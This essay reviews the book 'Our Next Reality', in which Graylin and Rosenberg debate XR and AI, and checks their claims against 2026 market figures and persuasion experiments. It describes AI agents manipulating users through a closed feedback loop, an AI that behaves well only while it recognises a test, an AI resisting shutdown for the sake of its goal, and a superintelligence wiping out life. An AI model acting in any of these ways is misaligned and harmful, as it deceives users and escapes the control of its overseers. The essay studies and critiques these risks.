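# "Our Next Reality" by Alvin Wang Graylin and Louis Rosenberg: a debate about AI and immersive media

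## The book, its authors and what they agree on

*Our Next Reality*, by Alvin Wang Graylin and Louis Rosenberg, is about how artificial intelligence (AI) and immersive media will affect society as they develop together. Immersive media surround a person with digital content instead of showing it on a flat screen. The book is a debate in 13 chapters, each built on a question, with Graylin making the hopeful case and Rosenberg the case for worry. The e-book came out on 5 March 2024 and the hardcover on 4 June. Neal Stephenson, the novelist who coined the word "metaverse" in *Snow Crash* (1992), wrote the foreword.

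### Two careers

Rosenberg started as a graduate student at Stanford when virtual reality (VR) was new. In VR, a headset replaces what the user sees and hears with a simulated world. He did research in NASA's early VR laboratory, where people enjoyed a quick demonstration but then wanted to stop. He decided this was because the headset cut them off from the room around them. He told this story to the podcaster Kent Bye in *“Our Next Reality” Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, a Voices of VR interview with both authors recorded in February 2024.

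The Air Force Research Laboratory then paid Rosenberg to try the opposite. His Virtual Fixtures platform, built around 1992, let people handle real and virtual objects at the same time, and they were happy to do so for long periods. His publisher calls it the first mixed-reality system. It was an early form of augmented or mixed reality (AR), in which glasses or a headset add digital content to the user's view of the real world. Rosenberg founded the VR company Immersion in 1993 and took it public in 1999. He later sold an AR company to Google, and since 2014 he has run Unanimous AI, which uses AI to connect groups of people and pool their intelligence.

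Graylin's parents left China for Seattle in the early 1980s, when he was a child. According to *UW ECE alumnus Alvin Graylin envisions our next reality* (Gillam, 2024), he learned about VR as an undergraduate in the University of Washington laboratory of Tom Furness, a pioneer of the field. He also studied neural networks there, and later worked at MIT on symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write rules and concepts by hand. He founded four start-ups, in natural-language search, mobile social networking, location-based AR and data analytics. By the time of the book, he had spent eight years at HTC, the Taiwanese headset maker, including a period as its China president, and had worked in China for about 18 years in total. He often uses China as an example of how a digital society might work.

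Both men have made their living from the technology they predict will succeed. That is a good reason to check their prediction against sales, though it doesn't make the prediction wrong.

### Why a debate, and for whom

Rosenberg told Bye that books on these subjects usually come from cheerleaders or doomers, and that a debate would be better balanced and more interesting to read. Graylin thought that most people won't read several books on one topic, so the one they pick gives them a single side. He also thought that fear gets people's attention but gives them no hope, and he wanted readers to have enough of both to act.

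The debate format exaggerates their differences. Rosenberg warned that readers would see Graylin as entirely optimistic and him as entirely pessimistic, and said that neither was true. Rosenberg expects AR to arrive sooner than Graylin does, as Graylin pointed out during the interview.

The first four chapters cover whether the metaverse will happen, what AI contributes, whether the result will be centralized, and how the businesses around it will develop. The next two cover privacy and marketing, and the three after that cover art and media, medicine, and children's education. Three broader chapters follow, on superintelligence and abundance, geopolitics, and human happiness. The thirteenth is about how to get the future we want.

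Graylin told Gillam that the authors wrote for three kinds of reader: policy makers without a technical background, people who work in AI and immersive media, and the next generation of scientists and engineers. A short passage in the book addresses a fourth, a future AI that might scan the text. Graylin hopes this AI will learn to see humans as its ancestors and treat them well.

### What they mean by the metaverse, and why it needs AI

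Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. "Metaverse" is harder to define, and Graylin conceded to Bye that the word had gained bad associations because of what certain companies had done. Neither author uses it for one company's product. *Our Next Reality*, as paraphrased in Library Journal's review, describes the metaverse as a shift in society from viewing flat media as an observer to having digital experiences in the first person.

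The two picture rather different things within that definition. Graylin describes an interconnected network of virtual worlds, or a 3D internet. Rosenberg expects the everyday metaverse to be the real world with digital content added so convincingly that people stop noticing which parts are which. He thinks fully simulated worlds will exist too, mostly as entertainment that people enter for a few hours, much as they watch a film now.

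Both versions depend on AI. To place a virtual cup on a real table, a pair of glasses must detect the shape of the table and the position of the wearer's head, then keep redrawing the cup so that it stays in place as the head turns. Engineers call this registration, and the illusion fails if the cup drifts. The device also has to track the wearer's eyes and hands and interpret speech, because a keyboard is impractical in a 3D world. Graylin and Rosenberg both say that AI does this work.

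Graylin blames a shortage of content for the slow progress of XR. He expects generative AI to make 3D worlds at least ten times more cheaply and quickly, so that eight billion people could be creators. Rosenberg put more weight on language models that take in live video and sound, which arrived while the two were writing the book. In a pair of glasses, such a model can process what the wearer sees and hears and offer advice. This made him think the whole transition was closer than he had supposed when they began.

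### Open or closed

Graylin and Rosenberg agree on three premises that underlie their debate. The first is that immersive computing is inevitable, because human brains evolved to take in information from a three-dimensional world. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, is coming. The third is that an open metaverse, in which devices and services from different companies work together, would be better than a closed one.

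They differ a little on how the open version would come about. Rosenberg doesn't expect the large technology companies to open their platforms voluntarily, because their closed business model makes a great deal of money and he sees nothing pushing them to change it. His hope rests on AR, because its users all share one physical world. He thinks it would be absurd for two people in the same street to see different content because their glasses came from different manufacturers, just as it would be absurd if an Android phone couldn't call an iPhone. Simulated worlds have no such shared place, so he thinks they might stay closed for a very long time.

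Graylin expects virtual worlds to connect with one another over time, as the early American online services did. Prodigy, CompuServe and AOL at first ran only their own software and carried email only among their own customers. They gradually joined the wider web because a bigger network is worth more to everyone on it. Phone networks developed the same way. Graylin thinks China will first build a closed national metaverse, in which perhaps a hundred companies serve more than a billion people. He expects other countries to watch, copy what works, and eventually connect.

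I find Graylin's mechanism the more convincing of the two, though neither is strong.

 

People standing in the same street already use different map apps and read different reviews of the same restaurant, and their shared location has not made those services merge. Rosenberg's comparison with phone calls covers only a basic connection, which companies could agree on while keeping the valuable content to themselves. Graylin's history also has a gap. The early online services gave way to an open web that already existed alongside them, and the social networks later built on it are among the closed platforms Rosenberg complains about.

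### Inevitability and the market of 2026

In the interview with Bye, Rosenberg made the prediction that this change is inevitable testable by giving it a date. He said that within 10 to 15 years, between 2034 and 2039, people would find it ridiculous that anyone ever walked along looking at a screen in their hand. He also admitted that in 1993 he had expected VR and AR to be everywhere by 2000 or 2003, and that he was "off by a factor of three". Graylin reached the same conclusion in a 1993 paper and missed by about as much. A factor of three understates the error, since the technology was still not everywhere in 2024. If the new forecast is off by the same factor, the phone would be replaced between 2054 and 2069.

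Worldwide shipments of virtual and mixed reality headsets fell 23.3% from a year earlier to 548,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Higher prices account for some of the decline. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) mentions that Meta, which sells about nine in ten mixed-reality headsets, raised its prices in April to cover the higher cost of memory chips.

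But Meta has also changed its plans. In October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company would invest in VR more slowly and release new devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Meta's headset and glasses division lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million. The company's next VR device, a pair of glasses weighing about 100 grams and wired to a separate computing unit, is due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99.

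Smart glasses are doing much better. Worldwide shipments of AI glasses rose 263% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026), written for the research firm Counterpoint. Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026) reports that another firm, Omdia, put the half-year total at 4.2 million pairs and still called the market small.

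However, 96% of the glasses in Counterpoint's count have no display. They typically have a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant. In 2024 Rosenberg described glasses like these as a first step, because an assistant that sees and hears along with its owner already changes daily life. It also raises the privacy problems that occupy much of his side of the debate. But by Graylin and Rosenberg's definition these glasses are not yet the metaverse, so buyers have taken up AI glasses before immersive ones.

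Glasses with displays are the better test, and they are growing from a low base. IDC counted 505,000 in the second quarter, only 43,000 fewer than headsets. It classes most of them as "extended reality", a term it uses more narrowly than Graylin and Rosenberg do. In March, Ubrani and Llamas (2026), also of IDC, expected display glasses to overtake headsets by 2027. Rosenberg's early observation at NASA holds up well here, since people given a choice seem to prefer a device that doesn't cut them off from their surroundings.

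The same figures are less encouraging for anyone hoping for an open metaverse. Meta has 94% of the market for glasses without displays, according to the Counterpoint numbers in Horne (2026), *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, so it has little need for common standards. The market for display glasses is more competitive. RayNeo, the leading maker in IDC's main category, has about a quarter of that category, and smaller firms like it have more to gain from working together.

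China shows little sign so far of the national metaverse that Graylin expects. TechNode reported that smart eyewear shipments there fell 8% in the second quarter, to 611,000, the first decline on record. Shipments of display glasses and headsets grew strongly, but those of glasses without displays slumped. The research firm CINNO separately counted 240,000 consumer sales in the third quarter, up 10%, according to *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 观点网. Both figures are far below a billion users, although Graylin gave no date and people could enter such a network through a phone.

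Virtual worlds on ordinary screens have far more users than there are headsets. Bye mentioned an estimate by Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, that platforms resembling an early metaverse had 600 million monthly users. The estimate is now more than two years old. Nearly all of those people must be using phones, consoles and computers, so the figure shows an appetite for shared 3D spaces but is very weak evidence about whether anyone wants to wear a headset.

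On present numbers, Rosenberg looks right that glasses are moving towards replacing the phone, but he again looks too early in expecting it by 2039. Four quarters like the second quarter of 2026 would come to about 14 million headsets and glasses of every kind. Ubrani and Llamas forecast growth of 26.5% a year to 2030. If that rate continued well beyond their forecast period, sales would reach roughly 90 million devices in 2034 and 300 million in 2039, compared with more than a billion phones sold each year now. Markets don't grow at a constant rate, though, and a cheap, light pair of display glasses with a good assistant could speed up growth a lot.

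## Rosenberg's warnings on privacy, manipulation and agency, and Graylin's reply

Rosenberg's argument starts with what the companies behind AI glasses and headsets could learn about their wearers. He makes this privacy argument in an excerpt from the book, published as *The AI-Powered Metaverse* in the magazine Innovation & Tech Today. The excerpt is credited to both men, but its wording closely matches Rosenberg's own essays.

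### From watching to predicting

When people enter a virtual or augmented world, someone else controls it. Rosenberg expects the controller to be a large corporation or a state, whose interests may differ from the user's. The controller will be able to track what users do, detect how they feel, and change the world around them.

Websites record clicks and contacts. A headset or pair of glasses can also record where people go, who is with them, what they look at and for how long, along with their posture, gait and walking speed. On an ordinary street, the platform would record which shop window made the wearer slow down. Some of Rosenberg's examples are deliberately uncomfortable and involve behavior nobody would report on a form, such as a second glance at an attractive stranger, a refusal to meet a homeless person's eye, or a little extra distance from teenagers of a particular race.

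Rosenberg next warns of a threat to what he calls emotional privacy, meaning protection against others inferring and storing one's feelings. He considers this potentially the most dangerous loss of all. Headsets can already track facial expressions, and software can infer feelings from them. He adds voice, pupils, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and the faint changes in skin colour caused by blood flow as further clues, and he thinks AI will pick up signals that no human observer could. He gives no figure for how often such inferences would be right. A fast pulse might come from excitement or from climbing stairs.

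The last step is storage. A platform that discards data right after using it can respond only to the moment. Rosenberg considers stored data much more dangerous because machine learning can find patterns in it across years of someone's life and produce a model that predicts how the person will act and feel in common situations.

Rosenberg doesn't want to ban the tracking itself. Avatars need their owners' expressions and tone of voice to convey feeling, and heart-rate tracking is useful for health and fitness. In an essay for Big Think, he points out that immersive worlds need behavioural data only at the moment they simulate an experience. They would therefore still work if storing the data were banned. That is true of avatars, but less so of assistants, which have to store something to remember last week's conversation, and this memory is a large part of their appeal.

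### The manipulation problem

A ban on storage also wouldn't stop a platform from using live data to persuade. Rosenberg calls this the AI manipulation problem. It concerns conversational agents, AI systems that talk with a user in real time by text, by voice or through a human-looking figure.

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, explains the danger with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal. His example is a thermostat. The homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual one, and the controller adjusts the heat to close the gap. A manipulative agent would work the same way:

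1. A sponsor sets a goal, such as selling a car or spreading a belief.
2. The agent delivers a message designed to move the user towards that goal.
3. It measures the reaction from the user's words, and perhaps from their voice and face.
4. It adjusts the next message to overcome any resistance, and the cycle repeats.

Rosenberg admits that human salespeople do this too, but he thinks the agent will have several advantages over them. It may begin with a file on the customer, and it can learn over time whether that customer is swayed by facts, emotional appeals or insecurity. The customer can't read the agent, because its friendly face reveals nothing about its purpose.

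Rosenberg's best illustration, from the Voices of VR interview, is a car dealer's website. Someone filling in a web form knows they are giving away information and may hold some back. If a friendly, photorealistic avatar replaces the form, the same person will chat. They may tell a human salesperson just as much, but they don't expect the whole conversation to be stored in a database that a billion other virtual salespeople can use. The personal data collected in one conversation makes the next more persuasive.

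Glasses would extend this from website visits to the whole day. Rosenberg (2026), in an essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, rejects the common idea that AI is just a tool. A tool such as a bicycle amplifies its user's effort and leaves the user in control. He compares a worn assistant to a prosthetic because it takes input from the wearer and also feeds advice back, forming a loop. The wearer may not know whether they, the assistant or the company that supplied it is in control. Rosenberg fears that people will lose their agency, which is their ability to form their own beliefs and make their own choices.

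### Rights, rules and European law

Rosenberg proposes six rights for users of immersive worlds. His Big Think essay explains three of them:

- **Authentic experiences.** Suppose a passer-by overhears a car's owner praising it to a friend, and a sponsor has staged the whole scene for that one passer-by. Rosenberg would require promotional people and objects to look and sound different from everything else.
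- **Emotional privacy.** Platforms could not infer emotion from vital signs or from expressions too brief for a human to notice. They would need consent for each application before building an emotional profile, if the law allowed such profiles at all.
- **Behavioural privacy.** Platforms could not store records of behaviour over time or link them to emotional data.

In the interview, Bye listed the other three as access, equality and dignity; conversational authenticity; and real-world alternatives. The last two seem, from their names, to be a right to honest treatment by an agent and a right to get by without a headset.

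He proposes separate rules for agents. In a 2025 article for VentureBeat, he wrote that agents should not optimise their persuasion by analysing people's reactions and repeatedly adjusting their tactics. They should state their objectives at the start and have no access to personal data that could help them sway the user. By January 2026 he had specified that agents could use this kind of closed loop to influence someone only when the person had asked for help with that decision or belief, and only in medical, health and educational applications that the person had opted into. He would also require agents to disclose when they speak for a sponsor, though he would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising.

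European law covers part of this, but Rosenberg complained in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis that the EU's AI Act deals with the problem only "peripherally". The text the EU adopted in 2024 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It also forbids systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

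A car dealer's avatar that watches a customer's face would fall outside the workplace and school ban. Whether it broke the rule on manipulation would depend on the harm, and overcharging for a car might not be harmful enough. The Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI is weaker than a duty to tell them what the AI is trying to achieve. Rosenberg's rules would forbid the method, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove harm.

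### Graylin's price for privacy

Graylin doesn't dispute what the technology can do. Bye read him a line from the book, "we have all lost our privacy many years ago", and called it a little defeatist. Graylin stood by it, saying that phones, credit cards and browser cookies already track most of what people do. He added that people who say they care about privacy will still give out an email address at an event in exchange for a trinket.

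Graylin himself wants AI glasses that watch and listen all the time, because an assistant that knows more about him can give better advice. "Everything has a price," he told Bye, and he thinks people now get a bad deal because they give up their privacy for cat pictures. He expects they would be happier to give it up in return for real knowledge.

Rosenberg agreed that people have little privacy left, but predicted that in ten years they would look back on 2024 as a very private time. His car dealer example is also the best reply to Graylin. Unlike someone who swaps an email address for a trinket, a person chatting with an avatar doesn't know what they are giving away, so they can't judge whether the trade is fair.

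Bye raised the separate objection that people who let their glasses record everything also record those around them without their consent. Graylin suggested that a universal ID could solve this. People would attach standing permissions to it, such as letting a friend's AI use what they say in conversation, much as they now let an app see their location. He had also visited a professor's laboratory in Washington that was developing a device to pick out the voice of the person its user is talking to and block out everyone else. The device stores the voice print so it can recognise the same person later.

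This only partly answers Bye. The filter deals with sound but not the camera. Recognising a voice later means keeping a biometric record of someone who may not want one kept. The ID has a similar flaw, since the glasses would have to identify a stranger before checking whether that person objects.

Bye also feared any government holding an identity linked to everything he had ever done. He associated such a system in China with social scores and travel restrictions. Graylin, drawing on his years there, said that Western accounts of social scoring were mostly wrong. He said the system targeted criminals and people who didn't repay large loans, and was much like an American credit score. A friend of his who had closed a business without paying his employees could no longer fly first class but could still take the train. Graylin added that phone numbers already work as a global ID that governments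 can trace, and that people behave better online under their real names.

A couple of friends are a small sample. People who don't repay their debts are also not the people most at risk from a government that can trace everyone. Better manners online are a benefit, but they have little to do with consent. If phones already let governments follow people, that is as much a reason to limit the next system as to accept it.

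### Advertising or influence

Graylin and Rosenberg returned to the question on 12 June 2025 at Augmented World Expo in Long Beach, on a panel with Bye and Leslie Shannon, Nokia's head of trend and innovation scouting. Bye published the recording on his podcast as *Socratic Debate on Future of AI & XR from AWE 2025 Panel*. Rosenberg said that if he wanted to take away people's agency, he would put cameras and microphones on them and have an AI whisper in their ears. Shannon remarked that people would put the devices on themselves.

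She doubted that the danger was new. TikTok influencers already persuade people to refuse vaccines, she said, without using avatars. Rosenberg asked her to imagine an influencer who watched each viewer's reactions and adapted the pitch to that viewer. Graylin agreed with nearly everything Rosenberg said about the technology's power, and called for governments to step in.

Graylin blamed advertising for the problem Rosenberg described, because it means that "somebody else is controlling what's coming to you". He thought the problem could be avoided if the internet stopped depending on advertising. Rosenberg replied that the problem was influence, whatever the business model, since a state might want political influence just as a company wants sales.

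Rosenberg was once closer to Graylin's position. According to the survey *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* (2022), he argued that replacing advertising with subscriptions was the only way to remove the ethical and privacy concerns about the metaverse. By 2026 he expected companies to charge a low monthly fee for wearable assistants, and warned that sponsors might also pay to steer the assistants.

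His later view is stronger, since a subscription does nothing to stop manipulation by a government or by a company that takes money from both subscribers and advertisers. Still, Graylin is right about incentives. Advertising gives thousands of businesses a reason to pay for influence every day, and removing it would eliminate much of the demand.

### What the experiments show

Rosenberg's warning combines several claims that researchers can test separately. There is strong evidence for the first, that AI can change people's minds by talking to them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation averaging nine minutes.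 The AI moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive conversation raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports, at least for written conversations, Rosenberg's claim that AI will outmatch human persuaders.

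These participants had signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would otherwise choose to have a long political argument with a machine. That doubt applies less to an assistant in a pair of glasses, because its owner already talks to it all day about other things.

The same experiments support the second claim, that a conversation persuades better than a fixed message. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. These results don't show that adapting to the listener caused the advantage, because a nine-minute conversation also contains far more material than 200 words, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims strongly predicted persuasion.

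The techniques closest to Rosenberg's picture did poorly. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically, worked worse than just telling it to be persuasive. But in the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% were inaccurate.

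Selling a car may work differently from changing a political opinion. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. How much people learned was strongly associated with attitude change but only weakly with signing. Rosenberg's emotional salesman could therefore still do well when the goal is to get someone to act.

The third claim, that personal data makes AI more persuasive, has weaker support. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 820 people, appears to show a much larger effect.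 When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent in a debate, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher than in debates between humans, which could be due to chance.

However, both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters rather than directly comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, and the larger figure's uncertainty range is 26.3% to 161.4%. Hackenburg and colleagues made the direct comparison with far more people, so their small effect deserves more weight. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) still describes the wider findings as conflicting. Personalisation may also have effects that a single conversation can't reveal. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as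 a friend than as a tool.

On this evidence, Rosenberg's rule against using personal data would remove one of the weaker sources of persuasive power, at least in text. But these experiments gave the AI only details such as a person's party affiliation and a paragraph of their opinions, far less than the years of recorded glances, hesitations and heartbeats that Rosenberg fears.

The last claim is that a human-looking avatar or live emotional feedback adds still more. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, provide some evidence about avatars. They assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, no conversation, or one of four talking avatars: a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an ordinary woman. Participants then chose between pairs of products, with one product in each pair having less packaging. Those who talked to the ordinary woman picked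 about 0.4 more of the greener products, out of four, than those who used the chatbot. The two groups' environmental attitudes did not differ significantly.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the face from that of the voice, because the avatars had both and the chatbot had neither. Participants also chose from pictures of products on a screen and didn't pay for them. When 287 participants returned two months later, only the whale group still chose significantly more green products than the people who had no conversation.

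The result for the whale fits poorly with Rosenberg's argument that people will trust agents because they evolved to read human faces. The whale had about as much immediate effect on product choice as the human figures. The avatars had a deliberately animated look, so a photorealistic face might have more effect. Earlier findings are mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite one experiment in which text, voice and avatar versions of an agent had similar effects. In November 2026, *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) still listed the effect of adding a visible figure to a voice as a question for experiments.

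Their review of earlier work also supports Rosenberg's call for disclosure. People rarely noticed manipulation in a conversation, but they complied less when warned at the right moment.

Live emotional feedback is the most distinctive part of Rosenberg's warning and the part with the least evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the nearest test, using text conversations. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change the user's opinion most, based on the conversation so far. At each turn it chose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to models that their developers had already trained extensively. The ordinary versions could also read the user's replies, so the gain came from optimising for persuasion, not from observing the user more closely. None of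 these experiments had an AI adjust what it said in response to the user's face, pupils or pulse.

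## Where the authors part on culture, work and superintelligence

Rosenberg considers manipulation the most urgent danger from AI because it doesn't require AI much better than today's. But he and Graylin disagree more deeply about what happens once AI can do most of what people do, starting with art.

### Art and income

Rosenberg fears that AI could harm culture by taking away artists' income. In the Voices of VR interview, he said that most artists who push the limits of their field probably live on commercial work such as logos and graphic design, which AI now competes for. If that income disappears, fewer people will spend years learning to paint or compose. Meanwhile, AI systems, which learn from existing work, will produce far more pictures and songs than people can, and later systems will learn from that output. Rosenberg calls this generative inbreeding and thinks it could stop culture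 from developing.

Graylin thinks many more people would make art if they didn't have to earn a living. His parents were both artists, and his father refused to sell his paintings because he didn't want buyers to influence his work, but Graylin admits that few people will go hungry to make art. He thinks AI would also help people make it. A screenwriter, for example, could turn a script into a film without a studio or tens of millions of dollars. Graylin also argues that AI can do more than repeat the past, because its designers build in randomness that users can increase.

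Randomness produces novelty, but it takes trained people to notice which accidents are good and build on them. Rosenberg worries that there will be too few such people.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives Rosenberg a little support, though it deals with reasoning and not art. The researchers had groups of AI agents replay discussions that groups of people had held. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time. Agents running on chat models did so 85.2% of the time, and agents running on reasoning models 95.6%. That fits the fear that AI output will be more uniform than human output. However, a reasoning task, unlike a painting, has a right answer, so some of the extra agreement may just come from the agents being better at finding it.

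Rosenberg's bad outcome is more likely to come first, because it requires only that AI output stays cheap, while Graylin's renaissance can't begin until governments start paying people an income. Artists who give up before those payments begin won't be there to teach the next generation.

### Jobs

Graylin and Rosenberg hardly disagree about jobs. In 2024 Graylin expected AI to displace 10% to 40% of the population, or more. He had seen this on a small scale in China, where phone companies laid off 30% of their call centre staff after installing a language system he built in 2005.

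Shannon was the dissenter on the 2025 panel that Bye recorded. She argued that technology has always changed jobs, and mentioned Nokia's promise never to fire employees and replace them with AI. Rosenberg answered that the need for such a promise was unprecedented, and that this change was ten times faster than earlier ones. He asked what a radiologist, who trains for a decade, was supposed to retrain as. Shannon said a radiologist friend of hers expected to have work for at least 20 more years.

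Graylin said that AI would eventually replace all workers, and that this would be good if governments provided a basic income, housing and schooling. People could then study, travel or look after their children and parents. He thought denying the coming job losses was dangerous, because a government that doesn't expect them won't build a safety net. Without one, he said, the United States would suffer most, despite leading the world in AI.

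Graylin was vaguer about how to bring in a basic income. By his own account, company managers will cut staff as soon as AI is good enough, because that raises profits. The same motive will make them resist the taxes that would fund a basic income. Rosenberg worried more about agency than about income, because people supported by a generous state could still stop making their own decisions.

### Tool, patron, child

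Graylin and Rosenberg's *The 3 phases of AI evolution that could play out this century* (2024), an excerpt in Graylin's voice, divides the future into three periods:

- **Tool, for the first 10 years.** AI makes people more productive, and they begin to learn, work and play in an early form of the metaverse.
- **Patron, from year 11 to year 50.** As people stop needing jobs, AI supports them while they pursue art, science or whatever else interests them.
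- **Child, after 50 years or possibly sooner.** The world's separate AGI systems merge into one superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or group of people. It helps to unite about 200 nations and provides for everyone, and people send it out to spread intelligent life through the galaxy.

Counting from 2024, the second period would begin around 2035 and the third in the mid-2070s. Graylin calls these dates estimates and says the whole sequence depends on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. He expects a dark future if alignment fails or if people misuse AI on a catastrophic scale.

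Graylin told Bye that a superintelligence could govern as Plato's philosopher king, or at least advise the people who govern. Rosenberg was alarmed that people already hand decisions about loans and prison sentences to software that has no human values. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect a superintelligence to decide in humanity's interest.

### Does knowledge bring compassion?

Graylin has grown more confident that a superintelligence would be ethical by nature. He quotes Carl Jung, who said that people who understand psychology blame others less. He also says that readers don't try to crush children at board games, because people are more patient with those they don't fear. Because he thinks a superintelligence would completely understand psychology, history, ethics and philosophy, he expects it to be wiser and kinder than any human.

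The board game is a weak example. Adults go easy on children because they love them, or at least because nothing is at stake, and neither has to be true of a superintelligence. Understanding people doesn't make someone kind to them either. A good con artist understands people well, and Rosenberg's argument about manipulation depends on AI having that sort of understanding.

Graylin has a better argument from history. People accepted slavery 200 years ago, and he says nobody cared about animal rights 50 years ago. He concludes that we would be wrong to fix an AI's values at today's, since values change as people learn more. But the people who changed their minds about slavery could imagine being enslaved. An AI might know every fact about suffering without that knowledge giving it any reason to prevent it.

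Graylin also cites a 2022 paper that, he says, found links between compassion and intelligence. He doesn't name it, but it is very probably *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* by Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), which matches his description in date and subject. They propose comparing the intelligence of any two beings, whether animals, machines or something in between, by the size of the goals each can pursue. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog has larger concerns but probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. A human can work towards goals beyond their own lifetime.

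Doctor and colleagues define "stress" as the gap between how things are and how they should be, and "care" as concern with closing it. They argue that a being that takes on other beings' stress as well as its own has larger goals and is therefore more intelligent.

Doctor and colleagues propose a conceptual framework drawn from biology and Buddhist thought, but they don't measure whether cleverer beings are kinder, so their paper doesn't give Graylin the support he needs. Their main argument is that care drives intelligence, which is the reverse of what he needs to show. They also describe a loop in which the two increase together, but a being can enlarge its goals without including anyone else's welfare. An AI that wanted to cover the planet with solar panels would score well on their scale because its goals would be very large.

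### The AI that Graylin does fear

Graylin worries more about people than about machines. He fears that someone will use AI to make chemical weapons or new viruses, or to launch cyberattacks, although he doubted in 2024 that this could kill everyone. He also told Gillam that he was afraid of AI at an early stage, when a "young and impetuous" system has been trained on limited and biased data but is already powerful enough to affect people's lives. He compares it to a badly educated young person whom a bad leader can easily manipulate.

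This explains his request in the book that a future AI treat humans well. He thinks AI will learn its values as children do, from the example people set. A fully wise system wouldn't need the request, which makes more sense as advice to the immature system he fears. But a few paragraphs would be a tiny part of everything such a system reads.

He also suggests a more practical use for the metaverse, where developers could place AI systems in simulated worlds, see which characteristics lead to good results for people, and build on those. This is one of the few proposals in the debate that uses immersive technology to make AI safer. The approach would only work if an AI behaved the same way outside the simulation as inside it, and a system clever enough to recognise the test might not.

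Graylin expects a superintelligence to be ethical by nature, in which case alignment should matter only until it arrives. Yet he says the good future depends on "sustainably" aligning superintelligence too, which seems the wiser view.

### An alien mind

Rosenberg thinks Graylin is attributing human feelings to an AI that won't have them, since an AI can imitate human culture very well without being anything like a human inside. He asks people to imagine that the same AI had arrived from outer space, with its own intentions and an interest in its own survival. He thinks nobody would feel reassured, and he doesn't see why it should be less dangerous because people built it.

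Rosenberg argues that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without hating anyone. In his example, a superintelligence that runs on solar power realises that the atmosphere reduces the sunlight reaching its panels. It decides it doesn't need an atmosphere, and all life on Earth dies. As evidence that a more intelligent species can be this careless, he points to humans, who have wiped out many other species without meaning them any harm.

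Graylin replied that a superintelligence would have fusion power and wouldn't need the sun. This answers the example but not the broader argument, because fusion plants also need materials, land and cooling. He also said that everything depends on the goal people give the AI. An AI whose only goal was to grow might be dangerous, he said, but one whose goal was to understand the universe would value humans as a source of new information. He is reassured that Elon Musk's company xAI gave its AI the second goal. But an AI could keep some people around out of curiosity without letting them live as they choose, just as scientists study laboratory mice without giving them good lives.

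Graylin undermined his own case in the same conversation. He said that he wouldn't care what an ant walking across his table thought, and that a superintelligence would regard people in the same way. But he then hoped it would respect them as its ancestors. Humans share ancestors with ants and chimpanzees, and that has done little to protect either. He also said that a superintelligence would make better decisions because it wouldn't have human emotions, but without them it is hard to see why it would feel affection for its ancestors.

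Rosenberg warns against imagining that AI is like us, but he also assumes it would have self-interest and a will to survive, which evolution gave to animals and an AI might lack. He doesn't need that assumption. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The same logic underlies the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. Graylin said the atmosphere story sounded like that thought experiment, but Rosenberg rejected the comparison because he saw the paperclip disaster as an accident and was talking about a conscious AI with its own intentions. Accepting the comparison would have strengthened his case, because an indifferent AI can be dangerous without being conscious, and consciousness is the most speculative part of his argument.

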